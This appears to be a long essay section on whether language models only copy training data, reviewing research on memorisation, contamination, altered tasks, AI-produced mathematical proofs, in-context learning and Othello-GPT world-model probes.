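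The probability threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* was about 10⁻²¹, so a passage just above it would take some 3 × 10²¹ attempts to generate reliably. Even a probability this small can indicate memorisation, because over 50 tokens it means the model gave each correct token a probability of about 38% on average, which is high for a novel. Only 12.3% of the book would be generated word for word within 100,000 attempts.

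Models do store a good deal of text, especially famous text, and these figures are a lower limit, because a passage that fails the test may still be stored in a form that the prompt doesn't bring out. But verbatim copying can't account for most of what a chatbot writes. The sceptic's better argument is that a model can copy without repeating the words. It might take a worked solution from its training data and change the names and numbers, and a search for exact matches would miss this.

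### New problems and old exams

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data. It makes a high score hard to interpret, because the model may have memorised the answers instead of solving the problems. The obvious remedy is to test the model on problems published after its knowledge cutoff.

In a well-known early test in March 2023, the programmer Horace He tried OpenAI's new model GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Twenty problems is a small sample, and the recent ones may have been harder, but a gap that large is difficult to explain without some memorisation.

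Later comparisons were more favourable to the models. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write roughly a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular public test. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading models showed little sign of a drop.

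More recent models have done well on much harder problems than these. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians set First Proof, a challenge of ten problems from their own research whose solutions they had not yet published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist first claimed six solutions for an unreleased model, then said it had probably solved at least five, while publicly available models solved two. The company had experts review the model's output and ask it to expand some answers, so the model had some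 human help.

If a problem was published after a model's training cutoff, its answer can't have leaked into the training data, but the problem may still resemble earlier ones. Olympiad problems in particular draw on well-known tricks, so human contestants also benefit from practising on decades of past problems. To find out whether a model depends on this resemblance, researchers have to control how similar the test problems are to earlier ones.

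### Familiar tasks with one thing changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023) took eleven tasks that models did well and changed one assumption in each while keeping the rest of the logic. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and 7 + 2 gives 0 with 1 to carry. The procedure for adding and carrying is the same, but base 9 sums are far rarer in text. Models also had to give the output of Python programs if lists were numbered from one instead of zero, and say whether a chess opening was legal if knights and bishops swapped places.

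GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 and much worse in base 9. The same pattern appeared across models and tasks. The researchers also asked simple questions to check that the models had understood the changed rule, so misunderstanding the instructions explains only part of the drop. Models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, as one would expect if practice with a particular base mattered as well as knowing how to add.

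But the models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, which pure recitation can't explain. People also slow down and make mistakes in base 9. Wu and colleagues accept this, but suggest that a person with enough time would get the right answers. The models seem to use both a general procedure and learned habits, and to rely on the habits too often.

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested smaller changes in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Someone who can solve a problem about 44 kiwis can also solve it with 37. Most of the more than twenty models they tested scored somewhat lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

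The drop was small for the best models, and GPT-4o hardly changed. Desi Ivanova and colleagues (2025) replied in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* that the new versions may have involved harder arithmetic, and that chance could explain much of the variation. If a model is right 95% of the time on independent questions, its score on a set of 100 will typically differ from 95% by about two points.

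In another Apple experiment, which is harder to dismiss, the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points. It fell by about 17 points for o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

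One reply is that school problems rarely include a fact for no reason, so the models' answers were a fair guess at what the questioner wanted. Schoolchildren might make the same guess, and the study did not test people for comparison. This defence is reasonable for a maths test but weaker for reading the news, because news reports are full of details that are irrelevant to the question.

The most negative result comes from *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues (2025). Chain of thought means having a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. To know exactly what the training data contained, the researchers trained small networks from scratch on an artificial task. Each example applied two operations in turn to a string of four letters. One operation replaced each letter with the letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other rotated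 the string by one position.

The networks answered perfectly on the kinds of example they had trained on. The researchers then trained them on three of the four possible pairs of operations and tested them on the fourth, shifting the letters twice. The networks almost never gave an exact answer, although they had practised shifting as both a first and a second step. They also failed on strings of other lengths. A small amount of further training on the new case quickly improved the results, which Zhao and colleagues took as a sign that the networks learn case by case and never learn the general method.

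This clean experiment shows that written steps can look like reasoning without generalising. It is much less clear that the result applies to ChatGPT. Marcus's 1998 network, which was trained without odd numbers and couldn't copy them, also failed because nothing in its training favoured treating the missing case like the others. A network trained on only two operations has little chance to learn what an operation is, whereas a large language model is trained on thousands of procedures combined in many ways. It is disputed whether that variety is enough, and an experiment on a small network that lacks it can't settle the question.

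All three studies used systems from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but their designs are still useful. The smaller drop in o1-preview's score on the kiwi problems suggests that better models will lose less accuracy, though they may still lose some.

### Answers that nobody had

A more direct way to rule out copying is to ask for something that doesn't exist yet. In mathematics this means a proof of an open problem, but it is easy to mistake a solved problem for an open one. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, as SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts. The model had instead found ten existing papers that contained the answers, according to the briefing *AI and Math State of the Art*. The mathematician Thomas Bloom had listed the problems as open on his website because he didn't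 know of those papers.

Bloom later helped build a more careful test, FrontierMath Erdős. He chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult Erdős problems still open in August 2026, and the research organisation Epoch AI turned them into a benchmark. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, only an offline library of mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

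Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that in the first tests, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a cost of more than $220,000. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved, with or without AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that no model Epoch had tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, which is before any of the solutions appeared.

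Two out of 68 is a low score, but one genuine exception is enough to refute the claim that networks only copy. The score shows how often a model can do more than copy. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate from a trial on a broader selection, with solutions to 9 of 353 open Erdős problems.

Company announcements are a poor guide to success rates. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty in his field and thought seven were relevant; one of those seven had a Lean proof. OpenAI described the manuscripts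 as raw research data, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most to be right or repairable, but wanted the company to also publish the problems its model had failed to solve. OpenAI says there are thousands of these.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Anthropic's model Claude, and he released it as 17 million lines of Lean, too many for a person to read. The next day the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

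Their statement shows what such a check involves. Dozens of people ran the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that its theorem is the Riemann Hypothesis as the library already defined it, not an easier statement with the same name. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. It says that no reasonably small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a function of a table of numbers, although such circuits can compute the closely related determinant. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, compares the two results. They give different lower limits on the size of the circuit, so neither company's model had simply copied the other's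 theorem.

A day later OpenAI claimed that the least work needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers grows as n to the power 9/4. Of the claims, this is the most interesting test of copying, because Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the right exponent was 2. A model repeating the prevailing opinion in its training data would have said 2. The proof is not yet secure, because the Lean version covers only calculations without division, while the manuscript makes a broader claim, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*.

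The table is current as of late November 2026. It includes OpenAI's May 2026 result on the unit-distance problem, Erdős's question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

| Result | Computer check in Lean | Review by mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance conjecture disproved | Yes, in a later formalisation | Independent experts checked the proof |
| Astra's two benchmark solutions | Yes | Had not happened when Epoch announced them |
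| OpenAI's October manuscripts | About 42% of the main results | Patchy |
| Riemann Hypothesis | Yes, including the statement | Experts are still trying to understand it |
| VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic's proof passed three independent checkers; OpenAI also published a Lean proof | No full review on record |
| Multiplication exponent of 9/4 | A narrower version only | None announced |

The information on VP ≠ VNP comes from Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). A Lean check is strong evidence that a proof is correct. Lean has had bugs, but Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. ("Stochastic parrot" is a sceptic's name for a language model, which Aaronson used ironically.) Acceptance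 takes longer than checking. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general agreement among mathematicians before it awards its million-dollar prize for the Riemann Hypothesis.

### From copying to recombining

If no proof of a theorem existed, a network that produces one can't have copied it. A proof that appears new could still be a copy, but only if somebody overlooked an old paper, as in October 2025, or the model had access to unpublished work. When OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. Neither possibility seems likely to explain all the results with Lean proofs, and one result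 that wasn't copied is enough to refute the claim that networks only copy.

Human help more seriously complicates some of them. Alpöge chose which directions to pursue in the Riemann work, so some of the ideas reached Claude through its context. In a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The Erdős benchmark is cleaner evidence on this point because Astra worked through each problem without a mathematician's guidance.

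Informed critics say that the models recombine known methods with enormous patience, and few claim that the models only copy. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus called the unit-distance result "clearly impressive" but urged scepticism. The same post quotes Bloom as saying that the model succeeds by persevering with paths that people dismiss, "combining superhuman levels of patience with familiarity with a vast array of technical machinery".

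This is probably accurate as a description. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide to Alpöge's code, shows that the argument uses tools from several established fields, such as Galois representations and Iwasawa theory. Mathematicians usually work this way too. Quanta Magazine reports that an earlier AI solution used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, which people would call a new idea if a human had done it. Quanta also reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days.

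In a sense, these proofs do only recombine existing material, but recombination in that sense no longer limits models very much. The altered tasks suggest that any remaining limit lies in cases where a strong habit leads to the wrong answer and the model gets no feedback showing the error.

This is also why the proofs are weak evidence of how well a model can handle current events. Whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true does not change over time, so a knowledge cutoff hardly matters, and the problem statement includes everything about the world that a solver would need. In the Erdős runs, Lean also rejected every faulty proof, so Astra could keep trying for many hours until one passed. A model reading about the Maduro raid on the morning it happened would have only a few incomplete reports, some of them perhaps wrong, and no program that could check its conclusion. The same model could prove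 a theorem that had gone unproved for a century and still wrongly deny that the raid took place.

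## Learning a new rule from the prompt

A chatbot that reads this morning's reports has to find the answer in its context, because the answer isn't in its weights. A number puzzle is a simple example. Given the pairs (1, 2), (2, 5) and (3, 8), followed by the number 4, most people answer 11, because each second number is three times the first, minus one. Other pairs would lead to a different answer, so a network can't get the answer just from what its weights store about the number 4. In-context learning is when a model learns a task or fact from examples in its context, with no change to its weights.

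The three pairs don't settle the answer by themselves either. The rule

y = 3x − 1 + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

fits all of them whatever c is, because the last term is zero at 1, 2 and 3. At 4 it gives 11 + 6c, which can be any number at all. Anyone who answers 11 is assuming that c is 0, and a network can only get that preference from its training. So the answer always depends on both the context and the training, and the real dispute is about how far the context can move it.

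A chatbot's answer of 11 is poor evidence in that dispute, because 2, 5, 8, 11 is a familiar sequence and the chatbot's training data surely contains thousands of similar exercises. Researchers have therefore trained small networks from scratch, so that the researchers know every task each network was trained on.

### How attention uses examples

For each position in a text, a transformer's attention compares a list of numbers called a query with a list called a key from every position it can draw on. The comparisons give those positions weights that add up to 1. Attention then uses the weights to average a third kind of list, called values, from the same positions and passes the result on.

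The simplest known mechanism for learning from context is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. One layer attaches to each token a record of the token before it. Suppose an article introduces a Colonel Zarvenko and later repeats the word "Colonel". In a later layer, the induction head finds the token recorded as following "Colonel" and raises the probability that the name comes next. The model's weights contain a procedure for looking up names but no information about Zarvenko. In the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained, these heads formed abruptly, just as the models became much better at using earlier text. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

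Copying can't solve the number puzzle, because 11 appears nowhere in the prompt. Averaging the answers can't solve it either, since no weighted average of 2, 5 and 8 is larger than 8. But attention can also collect totals. To fit a straight line, one needs only the number of examples and four sums: the x values add up to 6, the y values to 15, the squares of x to 14 and the products xy to 36. The usual formula for the slope then gives

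(3 × 36 − 6 × 15) / (3 × 14 − 6²) = 18/6 = 3

and the intercept is (15 − 3 × 6)/3 = −1. A transformer with suitable weights could do this in a few layers. Like the filter with its fixed gain, it would turn new readings into a new estimate without changing any of its settings.

There are two main accounts of how trained transformers use the examples in a prompt. In the first, the examples only help the network select a task that it already practised in training. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, describe this as the standard theory, in which the network in effect works out which known task most probably produced the prompt. In the second account, training has produced a general learning procedure, which the network runs on whatever examples it receives. The first account would better support the claim that neural networks can only describe training data, because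 it would limit a network to tasks it had practised. The accounts make different predictions when the prompt follows a rule that was absent from training.

### Networks whose training is fully known

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* Each input was a list of 20 random numbers, and the output was a weighted sum of them. The researchers drew new weights for every prompt, so the network had to infer them from the prompt's examples. Twenty noise-free examples are just enough to determine 20 weights, so least squares, the standard fitting method, becomes exact at that point. The transformer's errors closely tracked those of least squares.

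The network cannot have been memorising functions in training and picking the nearest one. It had trained on about 32 million functions, and Garg and colleagues calculated that the best of these would typically leave an error of about 0.2 on a new function, on a scale where always guessing zero scores 1. With 40 examples, the network's error was below 0.001. It did about as well when they trained it on only 10,000 functions. However, every test function was still a weighted sum, like every function in training.

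Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) looked for the point at which selection turns into learning, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They used lists of eight numbers and up to 16 noisy examples, and limited training to a fixed set of M functions. They then compared each network with two ideal predictors. One has the list of M training functions and averages them, giving function i a weight proportional to

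exp(−(sum of squared errors of function i on the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The other is ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls its estimates slightly towards zero. It is the best method if any weighted sum can turn up and not only the M on the list.

The networks trained on few functions behaved like the predictor with the list and failed on new functions. Somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ training functions (roughly 16,000 to 33,000), they began to behave like ridge regression and handled new functions almost as well as possible. Both accounts are therefore right, depending on how varied the training was. Networks above the threshold were somewhat less accurate on their own training functions than the list predictor would have been. The threshold is specific to this setup and can't be applied to a chatbot's training data.

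Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, found evidence for the critic's view. They trained transformers on mixtures of function types, such as straight lines and sine waves. Given examples of either type, the network identified the type and predicted nearly as well as one trained on that type alone. But it predicted poorly when the examples came from a weighted sum of a line and a sine wave, however many examples it was given. It also failed on sine waves whose frequencies were very rare in training.

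This is good evidence that the networks had not learned a general method for fitting curves. But their training never rewarded adding two types together, and like the training of Zhao's letter-shifting networks, it had so little variety that the result may not apply to language models.

A newer experiment had more success with something absent from training. In *Transformers as In-Context Samplers*, Adibi, Jafari and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to generate points from a drawing of a face with an outline and eyes but no mouth. When they put points from a smiling mouth in its context, it generated new points along the same curve. The task was easier than Yadlowsky's, however, because the network can place a new point on the mouth by averaging the given points nearby, which attention does naturally, without working out a formula for the curve. Adibi and colleagues note that the simplest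 version of the procedure they analyse can end up reproducing the points in the context.

### How training limits what the context can do

These experiments leave open how different a new task can be before in-context learning fails. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived an answer for weighted sums and a simplified form of attention. In training, some of the weights in those sums may vary a great deal from task to task and others hardly at all. The matrix C_train records this variation, and C_test does the same for the tasks in the test. The error is then

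error = (a part that ignores direction) + ⟨C_test, K⟩

where K depends mainly on the training tasks and ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and averages the result over the dimensions. For intuition, Letey and colleagues suggest a simpler measure of mismatch, in which the inverse of C_train takes the place of K.

Suppose there are two weights, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2 in training. Test tasks with the same variances have a mismatch score of (1.8/1.8 + 0.2/0.2)/2 = 1. The score drops to about 0.56 if only the first weight varies in the test, with a variance of 2, and rises to 5 if only the second varies, with the same variance. So the mismatch is nine times as large for rules along the direction that varied less in training, even though the network was trained on both.

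Letey and colleagues found that increasing the number of distinct training tasks sometimes increased the error on test tasks that lay in directions that were rare in training. A plausible reason is that a larger sample gives the network a more precise estimate of how rare those directions are, so it gives less weight to evidence for them. Their measure also predicted the errors of ordinary transformers, though only on the same kind of regression problem. If something similar holds for language models, they will be worst at interpreting news about the kinds of events that almost never happen.

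A network can fail even when the answer is in the prompt. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, analysed a one-layer transformer. Each input is one of K vectors at right angles to one another, and the query repeats an input from the examples, so the network only has to find the match and copy its answer. Training makes the attention score high for matching vectors and low for the rest. But if the test uses new vectors at right angles to all the training ones, every score is zero. Each of the K vectors then gets the same share of attention, 1/K, and the network returns the average of all the answers, which Deng and colleagues rate as no better than random guessing.

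Marcus's copying network failed on odd numbers for much the same reason: training had never changed the weights it needed for them. In Deng's analysis, small shifts did little harm. Text should rarely produce the extreme case, because an unfamiliar name is made of familiar tokens. Still, the result shows that a network cannot always use what is in its context.

Words raise a further difficulty, because an instruction can point to the wrong task. Tong and colleagues use the example of "please revert with the numbers", which in Indian English means "please reply", whereas a model trained on a lot of computer code may associate "revert" with undoing a change. They prove that examples can overcome this. Under their assumptions, the error of an idealised predictor after N examples is at most

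βe^(−αN)

where α and β are positive constants. The misleading word counts against the right task once, while each new example adds evidence for it. Say the word makes "undo" a thousand times more likely than "reply", and each example favours "reply" by a factor of 3. Seven examples are then enough to reverse the odds, and after ten the odds are about 59 to 1 in favour of "reply". If every example came with its own new misleading label, the evidence might never catch up.

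The guarantee applies to a real model only to the extent that the model resembles the ideal predictor, so it explains how examples could correct a misunderstanding but doesn't show that they will. Tong and colleagues also consider a long task that never occurred in training as a whole. A model may still complete it by following a plan of familiar steps, although errors accumulate and one unreliable step can ruin the result. This applies fairly well to news, because most unprecedented events have ordinary parts. But the theory assumes that somebody has supplied the plan, and finding the right one is often the hard part.

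### A language from a grammar book

Weighted sums are very different from a political crisis, so researchers have also given large language models material that their training data almost certainly lacked. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2024), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave models a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred sentences with translations. They scored the models' translations from 0 to 100 using chrF, which measures how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a reference version.

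| Translator | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Person who studied the same materials | 51.6 | 57.0 |

Later in 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process the entire book at once, translated English into Kalamang about as well as the human learner. Commentators often described this as a model reading a grammar book and learning a language.

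Aycock, Stap and colleagues checked that description in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024). A grammar book contains many translated example sentences as well as explanations, so they separated the two. Almost all of the improvement came from the example sentences. An ordinary translation program trained on the same sentences did about as well as a language model given the book.

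Their objection shows that the popular description of the result is wrong, but it doesn't refute the claim that the models learned from context. The weights contained almost no Kalamang, and the examples in the context made translation possible. The difference between examples and explanations matters a great deal for current events, though, because a chatbot reading about a crisis gets a few prose descriptions of it rather than 400 solved cases. The Kalamang experiments are weak evidence that a model can learn from such descriptions.

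### New rules in prose

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on material that they could not have learned in training. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing such material, including the laws of an invented country, manuals for fictional products and altered versions of real events. Models had to complete 1,899 tasks based on these contexts. The experts wrote an average of about 17 yes-or-no criteria for each task, and a model solves a task only if its answer meets all of them. When Dou and colleagues withheld the contexts from one model, it solved less than 1% of the tasks.

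With the contexts, the ten models tested solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. The table shows five of the ten models. Its last column covers the tasks that require finding a pattern in data or reasoning about a simulated environment.

| Model | All tasks | Data and simulation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 10.1% |
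| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 8.0% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that models are worse at discovering a rule than at applying one given in the context, but their breakdown of the results makes this doubtful. On discovery tasks with experimental data, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1%, well above its overall score, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%. Tasks with observational data and simulations lowered the discovery category's score. The category also had the longest contexts, averaging 16,700 tokens against 10,400 for the whole test, and every model did worse as the input got longer.

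In one failure, Gemini 3 Pro's prompt contained the manual for a fictional fleet of delivery drones. A user wanted to send hazardous material in gusty wind and told the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. The model correctly refused to use the command and wrote an alternative, but it left out the airspace request that the manual required and didn't enter the drone's number or destination.

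The marking is severe because an answer must meet every criterion to solve a task. If an answer had an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 17 criteria, it would meet all of them only 42% of the time. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1, at a lower reasoning setting, met 76% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. They call most of its failures near misses, which is too generous, because it missed by a single criterion on only 281 tasks, about one in five of its failures.

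In those 281 cases, about three-quarters of the criteria the model missed concerned local requirements rather than facts, such as a prescribed label or the treatment of a special case. For example, a rule somewhere in a 40,000-token manual might require any log of a skipped event to include a particular warning. The user asks only for a log of anomalies, and the model finds the skipped event but omits the warning. Zhong and colleagues could trace over 95% of such requirements to the context or task, but only 23% followed from the user's question.

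They then had the model list the requirements before answering, check its draft against the list and repair it. GPT-5.1's score rose to 28.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 16.1% to 22.3%. Lists from other tasks lowered the score below its starting point, and a general instruction to criticise the draft didn't help, so extra computing time can't explain the improvement. GPT-5.1 could recover about 94% of the requirements when asked for them directly. So in many of these cases it could extract the relevant rule from the context but didn't apply it when answering.

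The exact percentages are not very reliable. Dou and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to mark the answers, and report that it agreed with two other models more than 90% of the time. If that refers to whole tasks, a marker that failed every answer would already agree with GPT-5.1 about 80% of the time. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as the marker, and found that GPT-5.4 solved 3.7% of the tasks and a Gemini Pro model solved 6.6%. The paper suggests that strict marking may explain these low scores. The difference between less than 1% without the context and over 20% with it is more reliable, because GPT-5.1 marked both sets of answers.

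A companion test more closely resembles the evidence available on a breaking story. Its 405 tasks use messages, scattered notes and records of people's activities rather than tidy manuals, and one group of tasks deals with fragmented and revised information, according to Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life*. BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* reports that the best of twelve models, GPT-5.5, solved 22.2% of the tasks, and the average was 14.5%. Counting partly correct answers raised the scores considerably but changed the models' ranking little. None of these results covers GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026, which may well do better.

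A neural network can form a correct picture of something new from good evidence in its input, so critics who say it literally cannot are wrong. Given contexts describing them, GPT-5.1 answered hundreds of questions about laws and products that didn't exist when it was trained. It scored less than 1% without the contexts, so memory or luck can explain very few of its correct answers. The weaker claim that models do this unreliably has a lot of support. Training determines which evidence a network can use, and how much weight that evidence carries when it conflicts with patterns the network has already learned.

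A report of Maduro's capture should be among the easier cases, since it states the main fact outright and in a form common in the training data. It is harder to apply a detail from one paragraph to a question that doesn't mention it. A model might correctly answer that American forces hold Maduro but still give his name when asked who could sign a Venezuelan decree that afternoon.

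## Looking inside networks for a picture of the current situation

If a model reports Maduro's capture and then names him as the man who could sign a decree, it may have no representation of the new situation, or it may have one and fail to use it. Its answers look the same in both cases, but researchers can sometimes tell which is true by examining the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. Any picture of the current situation has to be in the activations because the weights are fixed.

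### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small program that researchers train to read a fact from a network's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a network's activations record where a key is in a story. They run the network on thousands of stories, save the activations, and train the probe to predict the key's location from them. If the probe also predicts the location correctly for new stories, the activations contain it in some form. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum.

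A successful probe is weak evidence of a world model, because the network may not use the information the probe finds when producing its output. A complicated probe may also compute much of the answer itself. Even a network with random weights preserves traces of its input, and a probe can sometimes work out the fact from those.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change the activations partway through the computation so that the probe's reading changes from "on the table" to "in the drawer", then let the network finish. If the network's output changes as it should for a key in the drawer, the network used the information in producing its answer.

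### A board worked out from a list of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced Othello-GPT, which Beckmann and Queloz use as their example of dynamic understanding. Othello is a two-player game on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change squares far from where the disc lands.

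Li and colleagues wrote each Othello game as a list of moves such as "C5, D6", with one token for each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc. They generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained a small transformer to predict the next move. The training data contained no rules, no pictures of the board, and no information about which squares are next to each other. On new games, the network's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

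To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy of the network without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. It still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on the full set of test games. Some of the removed games pass through boards that other games also reach, but the network had never trained on the removed games' move sequences.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, while slightly more complex probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. The more complex kind got about 25% wrong on a network with random weights, so most of the board information it recovered came from what the trained network had learned.

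The researchers picked a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the network's activations until the probe reported a black disc there. Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal. If the edited board had, say, nine legal moves, they took the network's nine most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves that were missing. Scored against the edited board, the network's predictions from before the edit would have averaged 2.68 errors, while its predictions after the edit averaged 0.12.

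The researchers repeated this on a thousand boards that legal play can never produce. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have contained these boards, so the network's predictions can't have come from memorizing which moves usually follow them.

The Othello result is good evidence that a network can form a correct picture of a new situation. There are far too many possible Othello games to memorise, and a random game soon reaches a position that no training game contained. The weights therefore held a procedure for turning moves into a board, not a record of the board in each new game. That board existed only in the activations while the network processed the game. The network had to work out the board from a list of moves, whereas a news report of a raid describes the raid directly.

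The rules of Othello, however, were the same in the test as in training, so the network handled new facts without having to handle new rules. Much of the news is like this, but some of it involves changes to the rules themselves.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect whether a disc was black or white. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so its record of a black disc reverses every turn. When the researchers trained linear probes to detect "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose from about 75% to over 99%. A failed probe is therefore also weak evidence that the information is missing, since the network may store it in a form the researchers didn't consider.

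Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's picture of the board more simply, by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations. One list turned "yours" into "mine" and left an average of 0.10 errors, while another erased a disc and left 0.02.

The intervention matters because a probe can find a representation of the board that the network doesn't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports results for Othello networks of several sizes. Even a one-layer network predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read the board from its activations about as well as from the first layer of the larger networks. But editing this representation did not change the one-layer network's moves accordingly, while such edits did work in a network with four layers.

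### Objects and beliefs in ordinary text

Stories and news reports also describe situations that change. In a test by Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster (2023), a text lists the contents of several boxes and describes objects moving in and out of them, and the model has to give the final contents of one box. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models could follow the changes to a fair extent, but the older GPT-3 could not. But a right answer doesn't show how the model got it. The model might search for the last sentence that mentions the box, which works until an object leaves the box in a sentence that doesn't name the box.

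Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) review earlier research in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They report that Belinda Li and colleagues found in 2021 that language models represent the changing states of things in a text, and that linear probes could locate these representations and help to change them. They also report that later studies traced part of the process to a few attention heads that record an entity's position in the text and use it to fetch facts about that entity.

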